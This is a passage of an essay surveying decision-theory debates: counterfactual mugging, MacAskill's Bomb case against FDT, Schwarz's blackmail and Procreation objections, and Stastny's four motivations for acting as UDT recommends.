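A loss of $100 is small enough that people may agree to pay without thinking hard about whether they should. One way to test the argument for paying is to make the loss larger. Suppose that after heads, Omega would save your life if you were the kind of person who would give up a hand after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for your hand. Some people still think this is a good deal, and others would keep the hand.

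MacAskill's Bomb case goes further. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and taking that box will certainly burn you to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

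CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and take Right. FDT recommends taking Left. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Assume that the simulation saw a bomb in Left, as you do. A policy of taking Left has an expected cost of

10⁻²⁴ × D,

while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is better by the prior unless D is above about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, and an updateless agent would take it even if the predictor made nearly one mistake in every 100,000 predictions.

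MacAskill argues that this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain of the state of the world and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well for people who object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. Paying Omega also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since once the coin has landed tails you know that paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Anyone who accepts the principle can therefore refuse without considering Bomb.

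Demski defends taking Left by arguing that it is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. Bomb specifies the predictor's error rate, so he thinks we should count the cases in which she was right. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about losing a bet that had overwhelmingly good odds. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't take back the stake, whereas someone looking at the bomb can still escape by paying $100.

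Bomb is a problem even for people who only partly accept UDT. Suppose you care about unrealised worlds in proportion to their prior probability, but only a fraction w as much as you care about the actual world. With the original prize, you pay Omega if w is above 0.01. In Bomb, you take Left if

100w > 10⁻²⁴ × D.

With D at $10 million, you would choose to burn to death if w exceeded just 10⁻¹⁹, because the worlds without a bomb were so much more probable. If this kind of concern is strong enough to make you pay Omega, it is easily strong enough to make you accept the bomb.

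You could avoid this by always giving the actual world a weight of 1, however improbable it was, and giving all the unrealised worlds a combined weight of w. You would pay Omega if w was above 0.01 but take Left only if w was above 100,000, so any value in between would let you pay Omega and avoid the bomb. But you would no longer be following UDT, and before looking into the boxes you would still have wanted to commit to taking Left.

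MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw, and a commenter on his post pointed out that this matters. If the simulation saw no bomb, the prediction didn't depend on what you would do on seeing one, so UDT also recommends taking Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about themselves would reason that they should take Right, because a simulation will end no matter what it chooses, while a real person who takes Left will burn.

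UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. The commenter thought this might be a fault in a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not in a theory for AI systems, because nobody needs to build them with those values. Before looking, a selfish person could still have wanted to commit to taking Left.

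### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT's advice in less extreme cases. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT says you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane. He argues that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, much as you can't choose how Omega's coin landed. He concedes that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

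His Procreation case is meant to show that FDT agents can do badly even by the standards of FDT's supporters. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 50 to you, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that you would never have existed if FDT had recommended against having children. Under FDT, not having children is worth 50(1 − r) and having them is worth 10, so FDT recommends having them when r is above 0.8. A CDT agent takes its own existence as given, doesn't have children, and gets 50.

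A commenter replied that Procreation is impossible, because the same reasoning would have to apply to your grandfather and every ancestor before him. Schwarz answered that your father's choice only has to probably match yours, which involves no contradiction. The case is a problem for theories on which your choice settles what other people running the same algorithm do. Updateless CDT isn't one of these theories, but an agent who follows it still pays Omega when the agent's policy influenced the prediction.

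MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours would show none. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". He thinks nothing in the physical calculators settles which description is right, and that the same is true of you and a predictor that simulates you.

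Schwarz suggests that you could more simply imagine being the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, instead of imagining that a mathematical function has a different output. Such agents could exist, so this is an ordinary possibility. Meacham's and Barnett's theories do something similar, so an updateless agent could adopt this supposition and still pay.

Schwarz also points out that standard decision theories are supported by representation theorems as well as by intuitions about cases. These theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on rational preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one of them, which James Joyce proved for CDT, can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to remain coherent when the agent supposes that it performs an act. He thinks that supposing a mathematical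 falsehood would make them incoherent.

He agrees that agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins have an advantage, but thinks they can get it without changing their decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and one that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate. A CDT agent would also pay Omega if it valued honouring such deals at more than $100. But that agent would pay because it wanted to, and the example doesn't show whether someone who cares only about money should pay.

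### Four reasons to act as UDT recommends

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny identifies four reasons why someone who doesn't already follow UDT might act as it recommends. Not all of them apply to someone who meets Omega once, without warning.

One reason to pay is that you have already changed your decision rule, as Son of CDT and Son of EDT have. In Nesov's version, this gives you a reason to pay only if you adopted a general rule before you met Omega.

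You might instead pay because you care about what happens in worlds other than your own. This can lead an EDT agent who has had no chance to prepare to pay, but not an ordinary CDT agent. With Nesov's deterministic coin, you would have to care about a world that doesn't exist. Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about impossible worlds, so this reason would not lead him to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi that he already knows.

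Even a CDT agent who has had no warning may decide to pay because it might be Omega's simulation. Besides the conflict with Omega's honesty, Stastny sees a practical problem with this argument. Omega could simulate someone who reasons exactly as you do but has different goals. If you want paperclips, it could simulate a version of you that wants staplers and still learn how your algorithm responds. Neither of you would then have a selfish reason to help the other, which is mainly a problem for CDT agents. An accurate simulation of a very intelligent agent might also require too much computation, and a simpler one might answer differently.

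Finally, you might adopt UDT because you have rejected every alternative. Stastny thinks this argument gets most of its force from the problems that updating agents have with credences about which observer they are, including their vulnerability to Dutch books. Those problems don't arise in the standard mugging, where only one person hears "tails" and knows exactly who they are, so you would be paying Omega because of a theory you had accepted for its success in other cases. Stastny also thinks that when you already know which branch you are in, whether paying counts as winning or losing is a matter of perspective.
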